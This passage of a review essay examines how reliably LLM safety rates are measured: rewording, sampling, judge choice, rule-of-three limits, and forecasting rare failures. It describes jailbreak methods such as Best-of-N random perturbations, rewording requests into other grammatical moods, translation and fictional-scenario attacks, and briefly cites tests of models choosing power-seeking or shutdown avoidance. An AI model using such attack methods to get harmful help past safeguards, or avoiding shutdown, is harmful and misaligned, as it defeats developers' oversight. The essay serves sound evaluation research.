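Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. The share was 86 percent on ARC-Challenge but only 52 percent on GPQA Diamond. These results support only the conclusion that totals were steady while roughly a quarter of the questions, and almost half of the hardest ones, changed result at least once. The team concludes more broadly that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

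A constant result can also be a wrong one. The highest share of constant results, 88 percent, came from GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Faghih and colleagues found that this model answers only about 16 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, so most of its consistency there must come from questions it always gets wrong.

Faghih and colleagues looked more closely at changes in single answers. With random sampling turned off, they gave 13 models questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, along with paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. In the least stable cases, however, the majority result across paraphrases differed from the original result for 23 percent of questions, and 47 percent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a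 test built around common misconceptions, was 52.3 percent with the original wordings and 52.7 percent when scored by the majority result, but its result changed for 16.5 percent of the questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

Their results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, do not fit the idea that changes cancel out. All 13 models had lower average accuracy across wordings than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If rewording raised accuracy as often as it lowered it, drops in all 13 models would be very unlikely. The models may have seen the original problems in training, which would make the published wording easier than any other. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the problem, since people who checked a sample agreed in 92 to 98 percent of cases, not all, that both versions meant the same thing.

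Faulty rewording is a bigger concern in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), which tested five older models, some of them specialized for medicine, on samples of 100 medical exam questions. After changes in sentence structure, the share of valid responses fell by about five percentage points, from 98 or 99 percent to between 93 and 95 percent. The software that replaced medical terms did not always preserve their meaning. For example, it replaced "auscultation," the practice of listening to a patient's body, with "stethoscope." The study is weak evidence that models are unstable, since a question may have a different correct answer once its meaning changes.

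### Refusals under rewording

Safety tests need separate evidence because developers train models to refuse, whereas a model can know a fact and fail to retrieve it. The most careful comparison is *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026). It tested 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Every model received identical text, with random sampling turned off as far as possible. A judge model decided whether each response gave useful help with something harmful, and its labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample. The table shows the percentage of requests that received such help.

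| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |

Paraphrasing changed the rate by less than 2 points for four of the five models, as the statistical view predicts. The other versions had less consistent effects. The Chinese version nearly doubled GPT-4o mini's rate and halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and indirect questions cut DeepSeek-V3's by almost two thirds. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and only one of those, GPT-4o mini's in Chinese, was an increase. Zhou and colleagues note that their tests could have missed moderate effects.

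Responses to individual requests varied more than the rates. Between 5 and 13 percent of requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original wording but harmful help in at least one other version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was at most 14.9 percent for any one wording, but 27.8 percent of the requests succeeded in at least one of the five. To check whether this was random, the team sent each original request five times to two of the models. The text of the responses often changed, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe for either model, so the wording was responsible for the differences.

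A share like 27.8 percent can only grow as a tester adds more wordings, so it describes someone who keeps rephrasing a request until it works, while a rate describes someone who asks once. Zhou and colleagues call the original wording an optimistic estimate of a model's vulnerability, which is true for persistent users. For users who each ask once in their own words, the relevant number is the average over wordings, and for most of these models it was no higher than the rate for the original wording.

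*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) also found that overall rates held steady while answers to individual requests varied, using more versions of each request. The study started with 65 requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, mostly about malicious software, and altered each one in 25 ways. GPT-4o refused 95.6 percent of the altered requests and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7 percent. But GPT-4o complied at least partly with one or more versions of 28 percent of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 32 percent.

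The type of content requested affected compliance more than the phrasing did. When asked for the text of a ransom message, GPT-4.1 complied at least partly with 24 percent of the versions and GPT-4o with 16 percent. Neither model ever complied when asked for malware code. Reporting a separate rate for each type is therefore more informative than pooling them. Some of the alterations also changed the request itself, for example by asking only for a high-level description, so part of the compliance may have been reasonable.

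Models can respond inconsistently to harmless requests too. Zhou and colleagues reworded the 250 safe questions from XSTest in the same way, and 6 to 18 percent of them went from being answered to being refused in at least one version. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a larger collection, ParaGuard, with about 10,000 harmless prompts based on 2,000 originals. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it accepted, and calculated a score from differences in how the model processed them. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7 percent of the prompts, but 41 percent of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold for severe inconsistency, compared with 0.4 percent of Qwen's.

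The ParaGuard result suggests that models with equal rates can behave very differently on prompts close to those they refuse. But the evidence is indirect, because the score combines word representations, predicted probabilities and the model's uncertainty, and does not count contradictory decisions. The accepted prompts used for comparison can also come from anywhere in the collection, so they may not be rewordings of the refused prompt.

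### When a whole rate moves

The strongest evidence against stable rates comes from *Mood Matters*, by Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026). They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and sampled ten answers to each request from each of 16 open models. They counted a request as successful if any of the ten answers was harmful. Changing only the grammar raised the success rate by 15 points for the most stable model and 71 points for the least stable one. The same form was the worst for all 16 models, so the changes did not cancel out.

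Counting the best of ten attempts makes such shifts look larger. If every request has a 5 percent chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts succeed at least once 40 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent, the figure is 89 percent, so a rise of 15 points per attempt becomes a rise of 49 points. In a separate test on a small Gemma model, the increase was 60 points with ten random attempts and 24 points with a single answer generated without randomness. Even the smaller increase is far larger than an error margin of a few points.

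Klerings and colleagues trace the problem to training data. Commands were heavily overrepresented in three public datasets used to train such models, so the models had learned to refuse partly on the basis of grammar. Training on more varied sentences reduced the worst success rate from 85 to 8 percent. This helps explain why paraphrasing barely changed the rates that Zhou and colleagues measured. Mixed paraphrases make some requests more likely to succeed and others less likely, but a change that affects every request in the same way can expose a gap in training. A rate measured only on commands may not hold for questions, which users also ask.

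### Asking the same thing again

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, kept the wording fixed and varied only the sampling. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, across four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of the 20 in 92.5 percent of cases. When Larsen compared only answers at the same temperature, the figure was 98.7 percent at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

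Much of this variation came from borderline cases. When Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, 89 percent of those involving copyright were highly unstable, compared with none of those about self-harm. Merging partial compliance with refusal reduced the average share of requests with changing labels from 25 to 11 percent. The judge also added some noise. In 154 cases, Qwen 2.5 produced identical text five times, and the judge gave inconsistent labels in nine of them.

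Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is not enough. That is true for identifying fragile prompts, but estimating a rate takes fewer answers. If the sampling settings match those in use, one answer from each of 876 prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the average probability of compliance, because chance refusals and chance compliances balance out on average. More answers per prompt make the estimate more precise but don't shift it systematically.

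Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, appears to contradict this view. When Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS 20B answered each of 90 prompts three times, their safety scores were nearly equal, at 0.978 and 0.989. When they answered each of the same prompts 100 times, Gemma 3N failed 19.5 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 20B failed 7.8 percent. Broadwater attributes the difference to the number of samples.

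The number of samples cannot fully explain the difference, since three answers per prompt and 100 answers per prompt estimate the same average. The score gives half credit to a response that fails to refuse clearly but does no direct harm. Applying that rule to the labels from the longer test gives 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Chance is unlikely to explain how far these are from the original scores, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as how the judge graded the responses. The definition of failure also matters, because the larger rates include incoherent text and unclear refusals. Only 5.4 percent of Gemma's responses and 1.3 percent of GPT-OSS's were harmful.

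### Whether safety behavior is less stable than accuracy

The share of items whose result changes does not look much larger for safety than for accuracy. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, the result changed for up to 23 percent of questions. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, it changed for 5 to 13 percent of harmful requests and 6 to 18 percent of harmless ones. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because one team compared the original result with a majority and the other counted a change in any version. In both areas, changes were most common where a model was close to the line between two outcomes, as with difficult science questions and requests about copyright.

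Prompts deliberately written to fall near the boundary between harmless and harmful show the effect clearly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful aim, each in five paraphrases. On average, all five responses were safe for only 53 percent of the requests. Some of the other requests drew unsafe responses every time, so the safety of the responses varied with the wording for less than 47 percent.

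Rates of other kinds of behavior have changed little when prompts were reworded. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored information about a user, paraphrased 50 of its test cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate on one type of misuse went from 36 to 34 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's went from 68 to 76 percent, a difference of four cases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines which of two things a model protects first, such as a dog or a watercolor left out in the rain. Rewording 262 of these dilemmas produced no statistically reliable change in any of the four models tested. Neither behavior is a refusal, so what Klerings and colleagues found about refusals need not apply to every behavior that matters for safety.

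Safety rates are still harder to establish than accuracy, for two reasons. First, they are often small. A drop from 90 to 85 percent accuracy leaves a model about as useful as before, but a 5-point rise doubles a harmful response rate of 5 percent. Second, harm is harder to judge than correctness. The judge that made accuracy look so stable for Hua and colleagues was given the right answer, while a safety judge has to decide how much help is too much.

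*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) measured the effect by giving one judge model 12 versions of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13 to 38 percent depending on the version, even though the responses being judged were the same. Rephrasing the instructions without altering their structure moved the rates of the six models tested by an average of 11 points. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that replacing the scoring method moved unsafe rates more than replacing the set of prompts did (median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points). The paper calls this result suggestive because its sample was small. A model's behavior may therefore be steadier than its published rates, but those rates alone are not enough to tell.

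### What a clean result is worth

If rates are stable, a tester can calculate what follows from a test with no failures at all. If a model fails on a share *p* of some kind of prompt, a test of *n* independently drawn prompts finds no failures with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in Srivastava's argument. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence. For small *p*, the answer is very close to

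*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. No failures in 520 prompts means that the rate is probably below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. If a million people made such requests, up to 5,700 of them could still get harmful help.

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known flaw would pass. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts has a 59 percent chance of finding no failures, which Kaur calls false certification. At a rate of one in 100, the chance is only 0.5 percent, so a clean result is strong evidence that failures are rarer than that. Kaur therefore objects to the idea that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, because they can be quite informative about common failures even though they reveal almost nothing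 about very rare ones. For rare failures, Kaur recommends evidence other than benchmarks, or tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, such as attack campaigns that usually succeed against unsafe models and fail against safe ones. Some researchers also try to extrapolate beyond the number of prompts tested.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model's failure rate has fallen from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the developer would detect the improvement only 23 percent of the time. If harmful responses halve on a test of that size, the drop may be due to chance.

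All these calculations assume that the tested prompts are a random sample of the relevant kind of prompt, so they do not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker. They also assume that the prompts are independent of one another, which is doubtful for most benchmarks.

### Why near-copies count for less

Many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, such as several phrasings of one request. If the 520 prompts were 52 requests in ten phrasings each, and the model always treated all ten phrasings alike, the tester could predict the other nine answers in a family from one. The test would then have only 52 independent results, and the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at almost 6 percent instead of 0.57 percent. If the model's answers to different phrasings of a request varied as much as its answers to unrelated requests, all 520 results would count as independent.

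Real cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the intra-cluster correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if they are always identical. For families of *m* prompts, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Kaur gives the example of prompts in families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1. The divisor is then 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. With families of 25, the divisor is 3.4. The formula is exact for the variance of a measured rate but only a rough guide to how much a clean result proves. Kaur recommends modeling the correlation directly when it is large.

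Studies of rewording show that the correlation can be considerable. In Heverin's data, GPT-4o complied at least partly with 4.4 percent of the altered requests. If these failures had been independent, about 67 percent of the original requests would have failed in at least one of their 25 versions. Only 28 percent did (18 requests), and they failed about four times each. If failure probabilities vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a standard assumption for such data, the correlation is about 0.25. The 1,625 altered requests then provide about as much information as roughly 230 unrelated ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern. If outcomes had been independent across wordings, 26 to 58 percent of requests would have succeeded in at least one of the five versions, but only 12 to 28 percent did.

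*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used templates for harmful requests, each with a blank to fill in several ways. Far more templates failed with every filling than would have if fillings failed independently. Yet the fillings were not interchangeable. For Apertus-70B, a large model, 12 percent of templates failed with the first filling, but 30 percent failed with at least one. Extra fillings revealed new failures, though perhaps fewer than the same number of new templates would have.

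If a model treats all phrasings of a request alike, near-copies add less to the estimate of its average behavior. But each tested phrasing then helps predict the responses to untested ones, so a tester can move on to other requests. If responses to different phrasings are independent, each one adds more to the estimate but does not help predict the response to any other phrasing. A tester therefore cannot count near-copies as separate evidence while also assuming that they behave alike.

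The same reasoning applies to repeated answers. Suppose a tester can collect 1,000 answers, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Running 100 prompts ten times each gives an effective sample of about 180, while running 1,000 unrelated prompts once each gives the full 1,000. Repetition is useful when the tester wants to know how the model responds to a particular prompt, but new prompts are better for estimating a rate.

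Published results often leave out the data needed for this calculation. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating the prompts as independent gives a rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response could be well below the rate per prompt. The card mentions that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses.

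## The view that rare failures can be forecast

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the model fails. A developer may also want to know what will happen when the model receives a thousand times as many prompts, and some researchers think they can forecast this from a modest test. They accept that nobody can tell in advance which prompt will draw a harmful response, but they argue that the risk of the riskiest prompts rises along a regular curve as the sample grows, so a tester can measure the beginning of the curve and extend it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known proposal of this kind.

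### Measuring near misses

A forecast needs more than a list of passes, because a model may have come much closer to answering some of the requests it refused than others. The elicitation probability of each prompt measures this difference. A prompt that elicits a harmful answer once in 500 attempts and one that does so once in a billion will both usually pass a single check, but only the first is likely to produce a harmful answer when thousands of people send it.

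Many prompts that look safe have a small but nonzero chance of drawing a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With random sampling turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 percent drew at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent for Phi-4 and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

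With so many samples, these totals are very sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers. The judge must have made fewer mistakes than this on Olmo's answers, since it flagged only 17.9 percent of the requests, but its error rate may differ between models.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt also takes a great deal of computation. The same team reduced the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity, so that harmful answers became common, and sampled from that version instead. They then gave each harmful answer *x* a weight to correct for the change:

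estimated probability = average of *h*(*x*) · *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of producing the answer, *q*(*x*) is the unsafe version's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce some harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The team could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would see no harmful answer about 95 percent of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

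### From the ten highest scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues start by converting each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with the probability, from about −2.9 when *p* is one in 100 million to −2.2 at one in 10,000 and −1.5 at one in 100. The double logarithm puts very different probabilities on a scale where the team argues the highest scores should fall close to a straight line.

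The next step is to rank the scores and estimate how rare each of the ten highest is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score counts as a level that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest as a level that about one in 100 reaches. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, the method fits the line

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

to these ten points by least squares, which minimizes the squared distances between the points and the line. The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, the tester sets the share equal to 1/*n* and solves for the score:

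*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

Reversing the two logarithms turns this score back into a probability.

The straight line implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log *p* by the same factor. If one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4, the exponent has halved and should halve again with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1, or one in ten. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no failures.

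Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three standard shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls almost linearly as the level rises. But this result describes the limit, so ten scores from a test of 1,000 prompts may not be extreme enough for the line to be straight.

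### The accuracy of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. The team used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecast. They mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would give one particular harmful answer, because they could compute this without sampling.

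The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. As a baseline, the team fitted a bell curve to the scores of all tested prompts instead of a line to the top ten. This log-normal method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst case 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The comparison suggests that ordinary prompts are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones, even when all of them come from the same source.

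The gap between the line and the bell curve was wider when the team forecast how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability, based on tests in which none did. The line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the bell curve by 3.3 to 4.0. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether any contained a key piece of the harmful information, which is closer to what a developer cares about. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

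The method also worked for behavior that no attacker was trying to cause. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary uses such as sales or medical advice, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The team acknowledges that answers to such questions may differ from what a model does when it can act.

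A developer can use the same curve to estimate the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. If prompt *i* has elicitation probability *p*ᵢ and each prompt gets one answer, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A million prompts, each with a one-in-a-million probability, would produce at least one failure 63 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the total risk was high although no single prompt was likely to fail.

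### When the highest scores leave the line

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the worst case among 2,050 other prompts.

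It is surprising that the forecasts were consistently too low, because the method has a slight bias toward forecasts that are too high. The highest of 1,000 scores may belong to a one-in-500 prompt or a one-in-5,000 prompt. On a logarithmic scale, it is on average rarer than the one in 1,000 that the method assigns to it. The fitted line therefore makes high scores look more common than they are, and Schwarzer and Niekum show that this raises forecasts made from ten scores. Something about the prompts or the models must have outweighed this bias.

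They identify two possible causes. The line may bend, so that the highest scores grow faster than the earlier ones suggested, or deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the test lacked. To demonstrate the second problem, they built a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were specially optimized attacks, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contains no attacks, its scores form a line that describes only the common prompts. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can succeed. Srivastava's argument about missed failure regions applies here too, even though the tester now has a probability for each prompt instead of a pass or a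 fail.

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model rather than the forecast, training it so that a line through the top test scores correctly predicts the worst scores in a larger set. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, whereas training the model only to lower its risk reduced the error by a factor of less than six. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. Developers can therefore partly control the shape of the tail, and testers can't assume that the tail will be straight in a model that wasn't trained for it.

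*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* generated 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 requests and found that rewording can also change a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19 percent in the worst rewording. But the distribution as a whole was predictable. Using 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings, the team accurately estimated how likely the worst of the remaining rewordings was to exceed various levels of risk.

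This is good evidence that tail regularity can hold where pointwise smoothness fails, but the test was fairly easy. The paper describes a random split of the rewordings, so nearly every request would have had some wordings in both parts. The forecast therefore had to cover new wordings of the same requests rather than new requests, and the second part was only a little more than twice as large as the first.

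### Repeated attempts at one request

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that makes small random changes to the text of a harmful request and tries version after version until one works. They found that its success rate rose with the number of attempts along a regular curve, nearly straight on suitable logarithmic scales. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that the slope varied widely between attacks, models and judges, and that nobody knew what determined it.

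Feng and colleagues explain the curve by differences between requests. In their model, each request has its own fixed chance *θ* of success per attempt, and attempts are independent. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is then (1 − *θ*)^*N*. Across requests, *θ* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *α* and *β*. Averaging over all requests gives the attack success rate after *N* attempts:

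ASR(*N*) = 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) · Γ(*β* + *N*)] / [Γ(*β*) · Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)]

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to non-integers. The fraction is the share of requests that have resisted every attempt so far, and it shrinks in proportion to *N*^−*α* for large *N*.

Feng and colleagues use *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4 in a simulation. These values do not describe any particular model, but they show how much differences between requests matter. The table compares them with a case where every request has the same 9.1 percent chance per attempt.

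| Attempts | Success rate if requests differ | Success rate if all requests are alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | almost 100% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish the two cases. Repeated attempts can, because the easy requests succeed early and the ones that remain are mostly hard. For a request that has already failed *j* times, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is *α* / (*α* + *β* + *j*), which falls from 9.1 percent at the start to about 0.4 percent after 100 failures. The chance falls even though no individual request becomes harder.

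To make a forecast, the tester tries each request *n* times, estimates *α* from the number of successes per request, and extends the measured success rate:

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) · (*n*/*N*)^*α*

When *α* = 0.4, about 40 percent of the requests that have resisted so far still resist after ten times as many attempts. If 26 percent have resisted 100 attempts, about 11 percent should resist 1,000.

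Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline, which takes the success rate in those 100 attempts as each request's true chance, had an average error of 12.04 points. It fails because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. For the random-change attack on GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the baseline predicted 77 percent and the new method 89 percent, while the true rate was 93 percent under one of the judges.

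Developers who measure only single attempts can also misjudge which attack is more effective over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the random changes worked less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained language model. By 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher success rate, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for ADV-LLM.

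### Competing curves

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on the worst prompt in a deployment, which is the one with the highest elicitation probability. Forecasts of the success rate after thousands of repeated attempts depend instead on the requests with the lowest probabilities, because attempts on all the others have already succeeded. Evidence that the highest probabilities follow a simple curve does not show that the lowest ones do.

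*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the curve at the low end. Under the Beta model, the share of requests with no successful attempt eventually shrinks at a constant rate on logarithmic scales. Biroli ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests and found that the rate kept increasing, which fits an alternative model where the probabilities are roughly log-normally distributed. Biroli then fitted both models to the first 100 attempts and extended them to 10,000. The alternative model's prediction of the share was off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's was off by a factor of 1.7 for one target model and almost 2 for the other.

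This disagreement doesn't undermine the forecasts that Feng and colleagues made for 1,000 attempts, because a factor of two in the small share of requests that haven't yet succeeded hardly changes the overall success rate. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether some requests will stay safe against a very large number of attempts. Biroli also points out that the far end of any such curve reflects the test set, since once all but one of the 400 requests have succeeded, the curve describes only that last request. Most of these experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do, but a test that changed the text showed the same general pattern.

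Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, report a clearer failure of the Beta model. They combined repeated attempts with a stronger kind of attack against a defense that has the language model check each request before answering. On Llama-3.1-8B, 67.0 percent of requests succeeded within 100 attempts, but a fitted Beta model gave 55.3 percent. For the other two language models they examined, it gave 18.9 instead of 22.0 percent and 9.3 instead of 15.0 percent. The Beta model was too low in all three cases even though the team had fitted it to the same 100 attempts, so it did not have to forecast new ones.

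This happened because the requests fell into two groups. Some succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and a single Beta curve could not describe both groups. The team had already allowed for a third group that never succeeded, but the problem remained. They declined to draw conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. Their fitting procedure differed from that of Feng and colleagues, and the formula that starts from a measured success rate would at least have matched the data at 100 attempts. Even so, a defense or a new attack can evidently change the shape of the distribution, so a tester should check that the curve fits the attempts already made before extending it.

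### The judge and the number of attempts

All of these curves count successful attacks, so they also depend on how the judge defines success. Biroli had two automated judges grade the same answers. One flagged 4.4 percent as unsafe and the other 0.3 percent. A human check found that 14 percent of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent for the second. The alternative model extrapolated well to 10,000 attempts with either judge, but its estimates of how resistant the requests were to attack differed between the two. A curve's shape can therefore be predictable even when the success rates it shows are wrong.

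Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found even larger differences when they compared eight attacks on three small open models using 50 harmful requests. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to a judge that only checked whether answers lacked refusal phrases. A language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing put the rate at 2.7 percent. In 31 of the 50 answers the team reviewed, the target model had only translated the request back into English.

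Another of their comparisons reversed when the number and arrangement of attempts changed. An attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64 percent of them with up to 25 answers per request, while one that uses fictional scenarios succeeded on 32 percent with only one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16 percent and the fictional attack's rose to 66 percent. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could make, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

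Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack. The phrase check counted at least one answer as a success for 100 percent of the requests, a trained classifier for 80 percent and the language model judge for 50 percent. A person who read the answers informally put the figure at about 42 percent. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. More attempts give a judge more chances to make such mistakes, so a rising curve may partly reflect the judge's errors. The study is small and its target models are old, but the person's reading suggests that much of the increase was real.

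### The same prompts, and nobody adapting

Jones and colleagues assume that the tested prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest that developers can come close to this by testing on past usage or running a small public trial, and can update the forecast as new prompts arrive. Their experiments cover at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would take too much computation. A forecast at the scale of a popular chatbot therefore also assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the range anyone has checked.

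Small differences between test and deployment prompts can make forecasts much less accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts for their password game only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. The usual checks that test data resemble real traffic mostly compare common prompts, so they would not reveal this problem.

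Feng and colleagues give a similar warning about their parameters, which describe one set of requests, one attack, one model and one judge. Their formula also assumes that attempts are independent, as if the attacker learned nothing from a refusal. This assumption is reasonable for software that makes random changes, and for large numbers of users who don't know about each other's attempts. It does not hold for the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues, who used each partial success to find a better prompt.

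## The view that models are regular in their own features

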